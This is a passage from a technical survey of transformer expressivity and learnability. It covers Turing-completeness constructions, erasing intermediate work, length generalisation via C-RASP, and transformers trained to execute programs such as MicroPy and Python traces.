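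*Rethinking the Role of Positional Encoding* (2026) proves that transformers without position encoding remain Turing-complete if attention covers only a sliding window of recent tokens. The counts of each token in the window carry some information about order, because they change when the oldest token drops out.

Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, avoid the exponential overhead by letting the network's depth and width grow with the logarithm of the number of steps it has to handle. In the hard-attention version, their vectors contain only −1, 0 and 1, and the best attention score is well above the others, so softmax with moderate weights comes close enough to hard attention for the network to generate the same tokens. By their calculation, bfloat16 is precise enough for contexts of up to about 10³⁸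 tokens, while rounding can break earlier constructions in short contexts even with 32-bit numbers.

Brösamle and Eckstein also trained small transformers to imitate a search algorithm on Sudokus. Models that kept their whole chain of thought failed once it became too long. Making the models larger helped, but raising numerical precision from 16 to 32 bits hardly did. For this task at least, size was the limiting factor, as their theorem suggests.

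### Erasing finished work

An ordinary chain of thought keeps every token, so the text grows with the running time even if the computation needs little memory. *PENCIL* (Yang, Srebro and colleagues, 2025) lets the model discard its intermediate steps. The model writes one marker when it starts a sub-calculation, a second before the result and a third after it. When the third marker appears, a simple rule outside the network deletes the intermediate steps and the markers and keeps the result.

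To calculate 12 × 13 + 5, for instance, the model could write 12 × 10 = 120, 12 × 3 = 36 and 120 + 36 = 156 as working, then give 156 as the result. After the deletion, the text contains only the original question and 156, and the model adds 5. Sub-calculations can contain other sub-calculations, just as functions can call other functions.

Erasing shortens the text most in searches. To find out whether a logical formula can be true, an algorithm may try both values of one variable, then both values of the next, and so on. A full record can double in length with each added variable, but with erasing, only the current branch stays in the text. For formulas with ten variables, the longest text fell from 13,804 tokens to 2,507. For a harder version with "for all" and "there exists", it fell from 151,661 to 649. The model still generates as many tokens as before.

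Yang and colleagues prove that a transformer of fixed size with this rule can simulate any Turing machine, using a number of tokens proportional to the machine's running time and a context proportional to its memory. The proof depends on when the model summarises. Suppose the machine's current state takes 1,000 tokens to write down. Summarising after every step would add 1,000 tokens per step, so the model waits until the text is twice as long as the state would be. About 1,000 steps then share one summary of 1,000 tokens, so each step takes about two tokens, and the text never gets much longer than 3,000 tokens.

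The saving affects which problems the model can solve within a given context. If the context length is polynomial in the input length and every token stays in the context, the model has room for only polynomially many steps, so it can solve only problems in P. If the model can erase tokens, it can run for exponentially many steps in the same space. That is enough to solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory. Most researchers believe that PSPACE is larger than P, but nobody has proved it.

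Yang and colleagues also used the Exponential Time Hypothesis to argue that an ordinary chain of thought needs exponentially many tokens to decide whether a formula can be true. The hypothesis was disproved in October 2026, so that argument no longer holds. If P ≠ NP, polynomially many tokens are still not enough.

### Moving steps into hidden state

A looped transformer applies the same block of layers L times per token, so it can take several machine steps before it writes a token. Zhou and Lu (2026), in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, adapt Li and Wang's queues to this design. Each pass through the block carries out one step of the queue machine, and only the last result appears in the text. This divides the number of tokens and the length of the context window by L.

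The window still holds s cells of memory, because each of its s/L positions now stores L sets of keys and values, one for each pass. The network also does as much serial work as before. Zhou and Lu assume that the input is already in this hidden memory when generation begins. They do not count the work of loading it or prove that reading a prompt in the ordinary way would load it.

The construction shows that the length of a visible chain of thought need not reflect how much serial computation a model has done. Zhou and Lu suspect that such a network would be hard to train, because the text contains only every L-th state and ordinary next-token training would not correct the steps in between.

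### The costs compared

In the following table, n is the length of the input, t is the machine's running time, s is the number of memory cells it uses, and c is a positive number that can be as small as one likes if the network is large enough. The entries leave out constant factors. Where precision or the number of layers depends on t or s, the designer has to choose a limit in advance.

| Construction | Attention | Tokens per machine step | Context window | Bits of precision | Layers |
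|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pérez and colleagues | hard | 1 | n + t | log t | constant |
| Merrill and Sabharwal | hard | 1 | n + t | log t | constant |
| Li and colleagues | softmax | log t | t log t | constant | constant |
| Li and Wang, one queue | hard | s | s | constant | 1 |
| Li and Wang, many queues | hard | sᶜ | s | constant | constant |
| Jiang and colleagues | softmax | exponential in t | exponential in t | t | constant |
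| Brösamle and Eckstein | softmax | constant | t | log log t | log t |
| Brösamle and Eckstein, with summaries | softmax | constant | s | log log s | log s |
| Yang and colleagues | hard | constant | s | log s | constant |
| Zhou and Lu | hard or softmax | sᶜ/L | s/L | constant | constant, repeated L times |

In the version with summaries, the model periodically writes a summary and continues from that alone, much as in PENCIL.

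The table leaves out width, which grows with log t in Li and colleagues' construction and in Brösamle and Eckstein's network without summaries. None of these constructions combines fixed size, fixed precision, a window of length s and a constant number of tokens per step without looping. Zhou and Lu's construction can reach a constant number of tokens if L is large enough, but only because the other steps take place between tokens.

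### Are real models just finite automata?

A deployed model has fixed weights and a fixed context window. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and its window holds a million, there are about 10^5,000,000 possible full windows. If the model always picks the highest-scoring token and sees nothing outside the window, the window determines everything that follows. The model is then a finite automaton, so it cannot be Turing-complete.

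This is also true of a laptop. One with 16 gigabytes of memory has roughly 10^40,000,000,000 possible memory states, so it too is a finite automaton. People still call laptops general-purpose computers because a program can usually handle larger inputs if the machine gets more memory. A comparable claim about transformers requires the same weights to keep working when the context window gets longer.

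Li and Wang's construction comes close to this standard, since only its position encoding changes. They also prove that the window serves as memory. Transformers of fixed size and precision with a window of length s can solve the same problems as Turing machines with s cells, up to constant factors, provided that s is at least the input length. Constructions that need different weights or higher precision for longer computations do not support this reply to the objection.

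The reply also doesn't cover a network that must stay completely fixed. Qiao and colleagues show that even unlimited precision is not enough for a fixed softmax transformer if its answers must win by a fixed margin. In an input of n tokens, each earlier token gets only a small share of the attention, so changing one of them alters the final vector by at most a constant times (ln n)^(L−1)/n, where L is now the number of layers. This bound tends to zero as n grows, but a single digit can change the result of a sum of any length. Jiang and colleagues avoid this limit by multiplying attention scores by log n, which keeps attention sharp on long inputs.

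At practical lengths the bound says little. For 12 layers, (ln n)¹¹/n is still above 1 at 10¹⁷ tokens.

### Agents with external memory

An agent can store information outside its context window, for example in files. Qiao and colleagues prove that, for every Turing machine, there is an agent that computes the same function on inputs of any length. The agent runs in a loop, with finite-precision transformers that select actions and execute them, along with a memory and some simple tools. Dale Schuurmans had already shown in 2023 that language models with external memory are computationally universal.

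If the external memory holds a Turing machine's tape and the tools read and write it, the transformer only has to supply the machine's transition table. "Turing-complete" then describes the whole system, and most of its computational power comes from the memory and the loop. The theorem also requires every step to be correct, but a trained model makes errors that can accumulate over many steps.

*Reasoning with Context Management and External Memory* (2026) combines PENCIL's rule for deleting finished work with access to an external memory. External memory is also finite in practice, but adding storage does not require a longer context window or a new position encoding.

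## Which representable programs training finds

A theorist or a compiler can set a transformer's weights directly, but training has to find them by gradient descent, which starts from random weights and changes them in many small steps to lower the error on batches of examples. Training often ends at weights that work only on inputs like those examples, even when other weights would work on inputs of every length.

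### Shortcuts that fail on unusual inputs

A finite automaton has a fixed set of states and moves between them as it reads each input symbol. It can track swaps among variables, for example. The simplest way for a transformer to imitate an automaton is to use one layer per symbol. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) call a network a shortcut if it gets the same results with far fewer layers. They prove that every automaton has a shortcut whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the input length, because the layers can combine the effects of neighbouring symbols in pairs.

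Many automata need only a fixed number of layers. Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes showed in 1965 that any automaton that involves only solvable groups breaks down into counters, which wrap around at a fixed number, and memory units, which hold the last value written to them. One transformer layer can imitate either kind of part, and the number of parts that must work in sequence does not depend on the input length.

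Liu and colleagues then trained networks with 1 to 16 layers to imitate 19 automata on sequences of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs was more than 99% accurate on new sequences of the same kind. Each network saw at most a million sequences, far too few to memorise the task.

In one task, a walker moves left or right along a corridor and stays put when a wall is in the way. Subtracting left moves from right moves does not give the walker's position, because blocked moves have no effect. But every move after the walker's last visit to either end of the corridor changes its position. A two-layer construction finds that last visit and counts moves from there. Liu and colleagues found attention heads in a trained network that picked out visits to the two ends in the same way.

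These shortcuts can break when the inputs change. For parity, a network can count the ones with attention and then use a feed-forward layer to decide whether the count is even. ReLU units have no built-in test for evenness, so the layer in effect stores an answer for each count. A string of 100 random bits has between 35 and 65 ones about 99.8% of the time, and 80 or more only about once in two billion strings. Training on random strings therefore gives the network no examples with 80 ones.

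Accuracy dropped when Liu and colleagues changed the share of ones in the test strings, and dropped sharply on longer strings. A classical recurrent network made no errors in either test, and neither did a transformer that wrote out each state and was biased towards attending to recent tokens.

### Functions that depend on every bit

Flipping any single bit of a string changes its parity. Ordinary code often computes functions like parity. For example, the last binary digit of a sum is the parity of the last binary digits of the numbers being added.

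The sensitivity of a yes-or-no function at a given input is the number of bits that would change the answer if flipped alone. Averaged over all n-bit inputs, sensitivity is n for parity, proportional to √n for majority, and 1 for a function that returns the first bit. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) shows that a transformer is fragile when the function it computes has high average sensitivity.

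On a long input, flipping one bit barely changes the average that attention returns. To turn that small change into the opposite answer, the network has to amplify it, either with large weights or with layer normalisation. For parity, the amplification has to increase with input length, and it magnifies small errors in the weights.

Suppose a transformer outputs exactly 1 or −1, and a small random change is made to its weights. Hahn and Rofin prove that, on long enough inputs,

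average squared change in output ≥ average sensitivity / n − a small term

The small term shrinks exponentially as the vectors get longer. For parity, the right-hand side is close to 1, the error of a network that always outputs 0, halfway between the two answers. This holds however small the change to the weights is, provided the input is long enough. For majority, the bound tends to zero, so the theorem does not predict this problem.

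The weights that compute parity therefore lie in a very narrow dip in the error surface, called a sharp minimum. Gradient descent can easily miss it, and weights that are slightly off may work on short strings but fail on long ones. In experiments with 4 to 30 bits, Hahn and Rofin found that sharpness rose steadily with length for parity. For majority and the first bit, it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose.

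Writing out the running parity removes the difficulty, because each step depends on only two bits, the previous result and the next input. Sharpness then stayed low even at lengths of around 300. However, the theorem covers only networks in which every token can attend to every other, which is not true of language models, and it describes the error surface rather than the path that training takes across it.

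### Tasks that offer no first clue

Early in training, a network improves by picking up weak correlations between a few tokens and the answer. Wu and colleagues' network, for example, first learned to favour digits near the top of the program. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, measure how large the smallest such clue is. Their globality degree is the smallest number of tokens that, together with a count of how often each token occurs in the input, make it possible to predict the answer noticeably better than by guessing. ("Noticeably" means that the advantage shrinks no faster than a power of the input length.)

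In their main example, a network must determine whether two points in a graph are connected. The graph's arrows form either a single ring of 2n points, with the two points on opposite sides, or two rings of n points each, with one of the two points in each ring. Any n − 1 arrows follow the same pattern in both cases, so a network has to use at least n arrows together to learn anything about the answer.

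The number of training steps needed rose roughly exponentially with n. A network with 10 million weights failed at n = 7, a graph of 14 points, after 100,000 steps with 512 new examples each. Limited expressivity does not explain the failure, since pointer doubling can cover seven arrows in about three rounds. Sanford and colleagues' networks did learn pointer doubling, perhaps because they could start from the short chains in their training data, easy cases that the ring task lacks.

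Abbe and colleagues conjecture that transformers can efficiently learn to beat guessing only on tasks whose globality degree stays constant as the input grows. They prove that training fails on a variant with either one ring or three, assuming random starting weights and gradient descent that averages over all possible inputs.

Globality and sensitivity measure different things. The parity of all n bits is as sensitive as a function can be, but its globality is low because the number of ones determines the answer. The parity of a fixed half of the bits is hard by both measures.

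Letting a network write intermediate tokens does not help if training rewards only the final answer and never shows the network which steps to write. Abbe and colleagues prove that training still fails on their ring variant in that case. The proof assumes random starting weights, so it does not cover a language model already trained on many worked examples.

Training on the right steps helps. When the examples listed the points along the path, the network only had to find the next arrow each time, and it learned the task easily. But it also learned how long the paths were, so after training on paths of 6 steps it failed on paths of 12, even though all the graphs had 24 points. Abbe and colleagues solved this by hiding all but the latest point from the network at each step and renumbering the positions. Networks trained this way on the parity of up to 30 bits could handle 50 to 55 bits.

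### Learning to combine known operations

A program combines simple operations, so a network that has already learned the operations might be expected to need few extra examples to combine them. Thomm, Camposampiero and colleagues, in *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms* (2024), tested this with LLaMA models that they trained from scratch. In one task, the input is a list such as

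`ab xy ab4fq wv7ql`

The network starts at "ab" and jumps to the word that begins with those letters, "ab4fq". The next word would have to begin with "fq", but there is none, so the jumps end there. The network outputs the right-hand neighbour of each word it visits, so the answer is "xy wv7ql".

The training data also included simpler tasks that together covered every operation the combined task needed, such as copying a list, copying it in reverse and following the jumps. The network learned the simpler tasks, but it needed about a million examples to learn the combined one, roughly ten times as many as for all the simpler ones together. It did about as well when trained without the simpler tasks, which suggests that it learned the combined task from scratch. A search algorithm that was given the operations needed only one example.

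The three other tasks, including multiplication, also took more examples to learn than their parts combined. Training the network to predict intermediate results in its middle layers reduced the number of examples needed. A model with 28 million weights trained this way learned the word task from 300,000 examples, while a model with 150 million weights trained without the intermediate results got every answer wrong with the same amount of data. These networks were trained only on the tasks, so the numbers may not apply to language models trained on large amounts of code.

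### A programming language for tasks that generalise

Some tasks do generalise to longer inputs, and a theory of which ones has developed around C-RASP, a counting version of RASP that Andy Yang and David Chiang introduced in 2024. A C-RASP program can count the earlier positions that have some property, add, subtract and compare the counts, and combine the results with "and", "or" and "not". The following program checks whether parentheses balance, as Bates's Turing machine does. L(j) means that token j is an opening parenthesis, R(j) that it is a closing one, and # counts positions:

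`opened(i) := #[j ≤ i] L(j)`

`closed(i) := #[j ≤ i] R(j)`

`bad(i) := closed(i) > opened(i)`

`errors(i) := #[j ≤ i] bad(j)`

`accept(i) := opened(i) = closed(i) and errors(i) = 0`

On the input `())(` it produces these values:

| Position | Token | opened | closed | bad | errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ( | 1 | 0 | no | 0 |
| 2 | ) | 1 | 1 | no | 0 |
| 3 | ) | 1 | 2 | yes | 1 |
| 4 | ( | 2 | 2 | no | 1 |

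The totals match at the end, but the program rejects the string because of the error at position 3.

Transformers are well suited to such programs. An attention head that weights all earlier positions equally returns the fraction of them that have a given property, and comparing two of these fractions also compares the counts. An extended version of C-RASP can also look back a fixed distance and use a position's remainder after division by a fixed number.

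Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* that an idealised learner generalises to longer inputs on every task that has a program in extended C-RASP. For each n, the learner is given the correct output for every input of length up to n/2. Among all transformers with a context of n tokens that reproduce those outputs exactly, it picks one whose complexity is within 1/n of the minimum. Complexity includes the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights and how strongly attention depends on position alone. Once n is large enough, the transformer it picks is correct on every input of length up to n.

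The proof works by elimination. Only finitely many algorithms have a complexity below any given limit. Each incorrect one fails at some input length, and the learner discards it once the training inputs are that long. The C-RASP program ensures that a correct algorithm remains.

Gradient descent uses only a sample of the inputs and may stop at weights that are neither exact nor the simplest. Ordinary training does not minimise this measure of complexity, although Huang and colleagues argue that standard starting weights tend to keep its position term small. The theorem also does not estimate how long the training inputs must be before generalisation begins.

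Experiments suggest that training usually fails on tasks without a C-RASP program, although the theorem does not show that it must. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on 17 regular languages (sets of strings that a finite automaton can recognise) with strings of up to 50 symbols, then tested them on strings of 101 to 150. The networks generalised on the 13 languages that have a C-RASP program and failed on the four that do not.

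Copying a string is easy when no symbol repeats, because the network can find the last symbol it wrote in the original string and copy the one after it. Copying is hard when symbols repeat, because several places in the original can match. Huang and colleagues prove that the algorithms their learner can converge to carry only about log N bits from the first N symbols to the rest of the text, but copying N random bits requires carrying all N.

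### Reading the latest value

C-RASP cannot express Krohn and Rhodes's memory unit. Huang and colleagues represent the unit as the task of deciding whether the last write in a string was "b", where "a" and "b" each write a value and "e" does nothing. Counting how often each value was written does not determine which came last.

Reading a variable in a program poses the same problem if any number of unrelated instructions can come between the last write and the read. Hand-built interpreters solve it with a recency bonus, but that bonus depends on position over unlimited distances, so its complexity under the idealised learner's measure grows with the length of the input.

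*On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (Sarrof, Du and colleagues, 2026) shows that counting is enough to check a list of actions if every write changes the value. Suppose a plan puts a ball in a bag only when the ball is outside, and takes it out only when it is inside. The checker can then locate the ball by subtracting the number of removals from the number of insertions, and a C-RASP program can check plans of any length. If an action can also set a fact that is already true, the checker may need to find the latest relevant action, and in some such cases no C-RASP program exists. By the same reasoning, a flag that alternates between on and off should be easier to track in long programs than one that the code may switch on twice in a row.

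### Two nearly identical languages

*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) compares two regular languages, (ab+bbaa)\* and (ab+aabb)\*. The first contains every string made by joining the blocks "ab" and "bbaa" in any order, and the second uses "ab" and "aabb" instead. Transformers trained on strings of up to 50 letters show a sharp difference between the two languages when tested on longer strings. The theory predicts that they will succeed on the first language and fail on the second.

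Recognizing (ab+aabb)\* requires distinguishing the state after "a" from the state after "aab". In both states, the string has one more a than b, but after "a" the next letter can be either, while after "aab" it must be b. From either state, reading "ba" leads to the state after "a", and reading "baab" leads to the state after "aab". The two strings therefore act as writes to a one-bit memory, which C-RASP cannot express.

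The language (ab+bbaa)\* has a similar pair of situations. After "b" and after "bba", the string has one more b than a, but the next letter must be b in the first case and a in the second. Two counters can tell these cases apart. One counts how often a b has taken the difference (a's minus b's) from 0 to −1, and the other counts how often the difference has reached −2. After "b" the first counter is one ahead, and after "bba" they are equal. The same method fails for (ab+aabb)\*, because the block "ab" raises the difference to 1 without reaching 2, so the gap between the counters depends on how many such blocks came before.

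Yang, Veseli and colleagues generalise this into a replacement for Krohn and Rhodes's theorem. Every regular language in C-RASP, without the extra position features, breaks down into parts that check balanced brackets up to a fixed depth. They also give an efficient procedure for deciding whether a regular language is in C-RASP. A simpler test rules out many languages. A language is outside C-RASP if two strings have different effects on the automaton's state, repeating either string has no further effect, and reading both, in either order, has the same effect as reading only the last one. The strings "ba" and "baab" in the example meet all three conditions.

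The experiments tested the theory on 125 languages, with training strings of up to 50 letters and test strings of up to 500. Networks stayed nearly perfect on the languages in C-RASP and soon failed on the others, even with ten times as much training data. For each language, the main results show the run that did best on the longest strings, so they show what training can achieve rather than what it usually does. However, averages over five successful runs per language showed the same split.

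### How long the training strings must be

*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that no algorithm can calculate, for every maximum size of C-RASP program, how long the training strings need to be for a learner to find a correct program. This holds even if a correct program within the maximum size exists and the programs use only two nested levels of counting.

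The proof turns polynomial equations into C-RASP programs. A C-RASP program can check that one number is the product of two others by counting letters in a suitably arranged string. So for any polynomial equation in whole numbers, there is a program that accepts only strings that encode a solution. A learner can distinguish this program from one that rejects everything only if its examples include such a string.

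Such strings can be very long. The smallest solution of x² − 61y² = 1 with positive y has x = 1,766,319,049, and its encoding takes more than 10¹⁸ letters. No algorithm can decide for every equation whether a solution exists, so none can calculate a length that is always enough.

This result also applies to transformers whose attention can average over texts of any length, because they are as powerful as C-RASP. If attention has a fixed number of bits too, we can calculate a sufficient length, but in the worst case it grows exponentially with the network's size and precision. For instance, a network with p bits of precision can accept exactly the strings that contain at least 2ᵖ a's. If p is 16, it rejects every string shorter than 65,536 letters, so shorter examples cannot distinguish it from a network that rejects everything. Many ordinary tasks need much shorter strings, but there is no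 general way to calculate how long they must be.

### Two ways to sort a list

The starting weights can also determine which algorithm a network learns. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to sort lists of 16 different numbers. All the networks they analysed sorted lists of that length perfectly. When they removed the second layer's attention, some networks still sorted perfectly and the others got almost every list wrong. The networks that relied on both layers' attention could also sort much longer lists almost perfectly, but those that used only the first layer's could not.

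The difference seems to come from numbers that are close together. Sixteen numbers drawn from 1 to 128 are about 7.6 apart on average, but in a list of all 128, every gap is 1. Networks that used only one attention layer failed even on lists of 16 consecutive numbers, which almost never occur in random training data. In many of the networks that used both layers, the first could handle the smallest gaps alone, and the second mattered more for larger ones.

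Small changes to the size of the starting weights could determine whether networks learned to use both layers. When both layers started with weights of the same typical size, 26% of networks did. This rose to 100% when the second layer's starting weights were made 30% larger, and fell to zero when the first layer's were made 20% larger.

When Gatmiry and colleagues trained networks to find the smallest number in a list, those that used one attention layer generalised better to longer lists than those that used two. The two-layer networks made mistakes when many numbers were close to the minimum, which happens more often as lists get longer.

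## Networks trained to execute code

Networks often learn a shortcut when the training examples do not rule it out. Researchers have unusual control over the examples for program execution, because an ordinary interpreter can record every step of as many programs as they like. Small networks trained on well-designed records have learned to run programs far longer than any they trained on. Large language models trained on such records have become much better at predicting what Python code returns, but they still make mistakes that an interpreter never makes.

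In an early attempt, *Learning to Execute* (2014), Wojciech Zaremba and Ilya Sutskever trained recurrent networks to read short programs one character at a time and write the printed result, with no intermediate steps. In *Show Your Work* (2021), Maxwell Nye and colleagues trained transformers to write an execution trace on a "scratchpad" before the answer, which worked better than predicting the output directly. On arithmetic, however, the transformers generalised only modestly to numbers longer than those in training.

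### An interpreter for a small language

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, designed MicroPy, a Turing-complete language for a transformer to learn (unrelated to MicroPython, which Qwenputer runs). MicroPy has procedures that can call themselves, conditions, and objects whose attributes can change, but no built-in arithmetic. A program represents a binary number as a chain of "bit" objects, each with a true-or-false value and a link to the next bit, and adds two numbers by working along their chains with conditions.

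The prompt contains the program's definitions, the current attribute values, the variables of each active call and the expressions still waiting for a result. The network writes one small step at a time. Each step either retrieves something from the prompt, such as a definition or the value of a variable, or rewrites an expression as a simpler one. For example, `If(a, b, c)` becomes `b` if `a` is true and `c` otherwise. To evaluate `foo(bar(obj1))`, where both procedures return their argument x unchanged, the main steps are:

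1. Retrieve the definition of the whole expression, which is a call to foo.
2. Retrieve the definition of its argument, which is a call to bar with obj1.
3. Retrieve the definition of bar, and record that x is obj1 inside this call.
4. Retrieve the value of x, and replace the call to bar with obj1.
5. Handle the call to foo in the same way.

After each step, PENCIL's deletion rule removes finished work, so the prompt holds only what the rest of the computation needs.

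MicroPy has infinitely many programs but only a few kinds of step, so Xu and colleagues designed the training data to cover the steps. One sampler generates random programs, runs them and turns every step into a training example. Random programs rarely reach some situations, such as a variable lookup inside a condition inside an operation that may have to be undone. A second sampler therefore starts from a situation, builds a program that reaches it, and keeps only the step taken there. It sometimes puts that program inside a larger random one to vary the surrounding code.

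The network is an ordinary transformer with ten layers and 59.5 million weights. It trained for about a week on eight graphics cards and saw roughly 500 billion tokens. The random training programs ran for at most 128 steps. Xu and colleagues then tested the network on procedures that people had written:

| Task | Input size | Steps tested | Longest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy bits | 2–10 bits | 2,250 | 422 |
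| Flip bits | 2–10 bits | 3,060 | 572 |
| Add | 2–10 bits | 12,753 | 2,365 |
| Multiply | 2–10 bits | 24,379 | 7,552 |
| Check a solution to a logical formula | 2–4 variables | 10,015 | 628 |
| Search for a solution | 2–4 variables | 172,251 | 5,020 |

The network predicted every token correctly. The same weights handled all six tasks, and the network used the definition of multiplication in the prompt instead of learning to multiply during training. Within its limits, it is an interpreter whose weights were learned, whereas every weight in *Loom* comes from a formula.

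The longest run had 59 times as many steps as the longest training program, but the longest single prompt had 2,197 tokens, within the 4,096 allowed in training. The network therefore generalised to new programs and longer runs, but these results don't show that it can generalise to longer inputs.

If the steps were independent, a perfect score on 224,708 of them would still allow an error rate as high as about one in 75,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a run of a million steps would almost certainly contain an error. The evidence is somewhat weaker than this calculation implies, because many steps in the same program resemble one another.

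The fixed vocabulary also limits how many different names a program can use, and a program's live state cannot exceed 4,096 tokens. Software outside the network performs the deletions. The results come from a single training run.

### What happens when a kind of step is missing

Xu and colleagues also trained networks on data that underrepresented certain steps. In one test, the network had to merge two lists of attribute changes into a single list of 52, which takes about 300 tokens. Its training data contained no merge that long. The network got the first 107 tokens right, wrote "obj182" instead of "obj47", and then completed the rest correctly. The right name was in the prompt but was not among the network's ten most likely predictions. The faulty step still looked valid, so its form would not reveal the wrong value now in the program's memory.

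Another network's training data had no examples of procedures that take no arguments. On a program that used one, the network got seven tokens wrong over 3,544 steps, all around calls to that procedure, and these errors were enough to make the execution fail.

The main network makes neither mistake because its training data include both situations, which Xu and colleagues anticipated from their knowledge of the language. The experiments do not measure how the network performs in situations its designers overlooked. Designers can list most of what can happen in MicroPy because it is small, but not in a production language such as Python.

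### Rewriting the whole tape

Two years earlier, Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, had based a scratchpad format on the Turing machine. From one step to the next, a Turing machine's tape changes in only one cell. The network therefore copies the previous line of its scratchpad with a few small changes. To add 4324 and 139, it writes:

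| Line | Calculation |
|---|---|
| `432e+13j (1,3)` | 4 + 9 = 13, so carry 1 and write 3 |
| `43c+1d (0,63)` | 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, so carry 0 and write 6 |
| `4d+b (0,463)` | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| `e+^ (0,4463)` | 4 + nothing = 4 |
| `4463` | the answer |

The letters a to j stand for the digits 0 to 9 and mark the machine's current place in each number. Each new line omits the digits the machine has already processed.

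Hou and colleagues used a position encoding that had worked well for copying. With this encoding, some attention heads attend only to the last few tokens, while the others attend to the whole text but have no information about position. After training on numbers of up to 50 digits, the network added 100-digit numbers with 98% accuracy. Networks trained to multiply by a one-digit or three-digit number reached 97% accuracy at the same length. Results on longer inputs varied considerably between training runs.

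To test whether the format suits algorithms in general, Hou and colleagues generated ten random Turing machines, each with 5 states and 15 symbols, and trained a separate network to predict each machine's steps. The networks were almost perfectly accurate on tapes two to three times longer than those in training. But the test covered only single steps, and Hou and colleagues acknowledge that errors could accumulate over a full run. None of the networks is an interpreter, since each learned only one machine.

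They also prove that a transformer can follow this format for a number of steps exponential in n, as long as no sequence of n tokens occurs twice in the input or on the tape. The network can then find its place by matching the last n tokens it wrote. A program that fills its memory with zeros breaks this condition.

### Teaching the format to a language model

Hua, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Imitation Game*, applied a similar idea to Qwen2.5-7B, an existing language model with 7 billion parameters. For each of 18 tasks, they wrote a Python program that solves the task and prints a chain of thought as it runs. These chains of thought follow three rules:

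- They write out every pass through a loop in order.
- Each step contains one operation and no inner loop.
- Before calculating, a step first copies the values it needs from earlier in the text.

The last rule separates finding a value from using it. If a sum uses a digit from 2,000 tokens earlier, the model first copies that digit and then adds two numbers that are close together in the sequence.

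After fine-tuning on short additions only, the model solved 97.0% of short problems, 92.5% of medium ones and 86.5% of long ones. Two formats from earlier research scored 24.0% and 35.0% on the long problems. When Hua and colleagues removed one rule at a time, accuracy on long inputs for the greedy-algorithm task fell from 62% to 11% without the unrolled loops, to 16% without the small steps and to 31% without the copied values. On long dynamic-programming problems, however, the model scored higher without the unrolled loops (74.2%) or the copied values (74.8%) than with all three rules (71.8%).

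Learning one task did not significantly improve the model's performance on others, even when they used the same kind of algorithm. The model learned separate procedures, whereas MicroPy's network learned steps that different programs share.

### Proofs that training finds the rules

These experiments do not prove that training will succeed, but *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* (Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis, 2025) proves it for an idealised two-layer network without attention. The network can learn binary addition, multiplication and "subtract and branch if negative", an instruction closely related to SUBLEQ that is also enough to write any program.

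The training set is a list of local rules. For example, a rule might specify what to write when both bits at a certain position are 1. Forty rules are enough to add two 10-bit numbers, although there are about a million possible input pairs. At each step, the network applies all the rules that match the current memory, and an outside loop feeds the result back in.

As a network gets wider, its average prediction approaches a weighted sum of the training answers. Rules that match the memory get a positive weight w₁, and all the others get a weight w₀ that is negative or zero. If k non-matching rules would set a particular bit to 1, the output for that bit is

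w₁ + k w₀ if the bit should be 1

k w₀ if the bit should be 0

The sign of the output therefore gives the correct bit as long as k is smaller than −w₁/w₀. For addition, this ratio is at least 4 and k is at most 1.

An individual network differs from this average because its starting weights are random, so Back de Luca and colleagues average the outputs of many networks and round the result. The number of networks they need grows roughly with the square of the number of bits.

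The proof assumes infinitely wide networks, an input encoding in which different rules do not overlap, and training data that explicitly include every rule. The memory size is fixed, and a larger memory requires new training, so the theorem does not cover length generalisation. *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) uses a similar approach for networks that pass messages along the edges of a graph.

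Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, obtained an exact result for memory of any size, but with recurrent networks instead of transformers. At each step, their network reads one cell of an unlimited external grid, updates a small hidden state, writes a symbol and moves. It learns by imitating a hand-written interpreter for Turing machines. The training data include what the interpreter read, wrote and did next, but not its internal state.

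A network with 4,335 weights was trained on 75 such recordings, covering five Turing machines and inputs of at most five symbols. It then ran all ten test tasks correctly, including those for five machines that were not in its training data, with inputs of up to 500 symbols. The longest run took more than 15 million steps.

To go beyond testing, Papazov and colleagues grouped similar hidden states together, which turned the network into a table of states and transitions. The AI model GPT-6 Astra then generated proofs that this table correctly simulates every Turing machine that works on binary inputs, and the researchers verified them. The proofs apply to the network itself only if its hidden states always stay within the groups, which the researchers tested but did not prove.

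The networks could have fit the training data without learning a general rule. For binary addition, Papazov and colleagues constructed a 14-state table that is correct on every input of the training length but stops too early on longer ones. Some of their networks were large enough to represent this table, yet most of those learned a rule that also worked on longer inputs. It is still unclear why gradient descent favoured the general rule.

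### Language models trained on Python traces

Meta's Code World Model (CWM) applies trace training to a real programming language on a much larger scale. The 32-billion-parameter model was trained partly on traces of more than 120 million Python functions (Meta FAIR CodeGen Team, *CWM*, 2025). Each trace alternates between the line that Python executes and the values of the local variables, with dots in place of values that have not changed.

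The Meta team measured the effect of the traces on smaller models with 8 billion parameters. In CruxEval, a test based on 800 short Python functions, a model must predict either a function's output or an input that would produce a given output. Adding traces to the training data raised accuracy on outputs from 44.6% to 73.9%, and on inputs from 45.8% to 51.5%. But the traces hardly changed the share of real software bugs that the models could fix, which was 18.6% without them and 18.4% with them.

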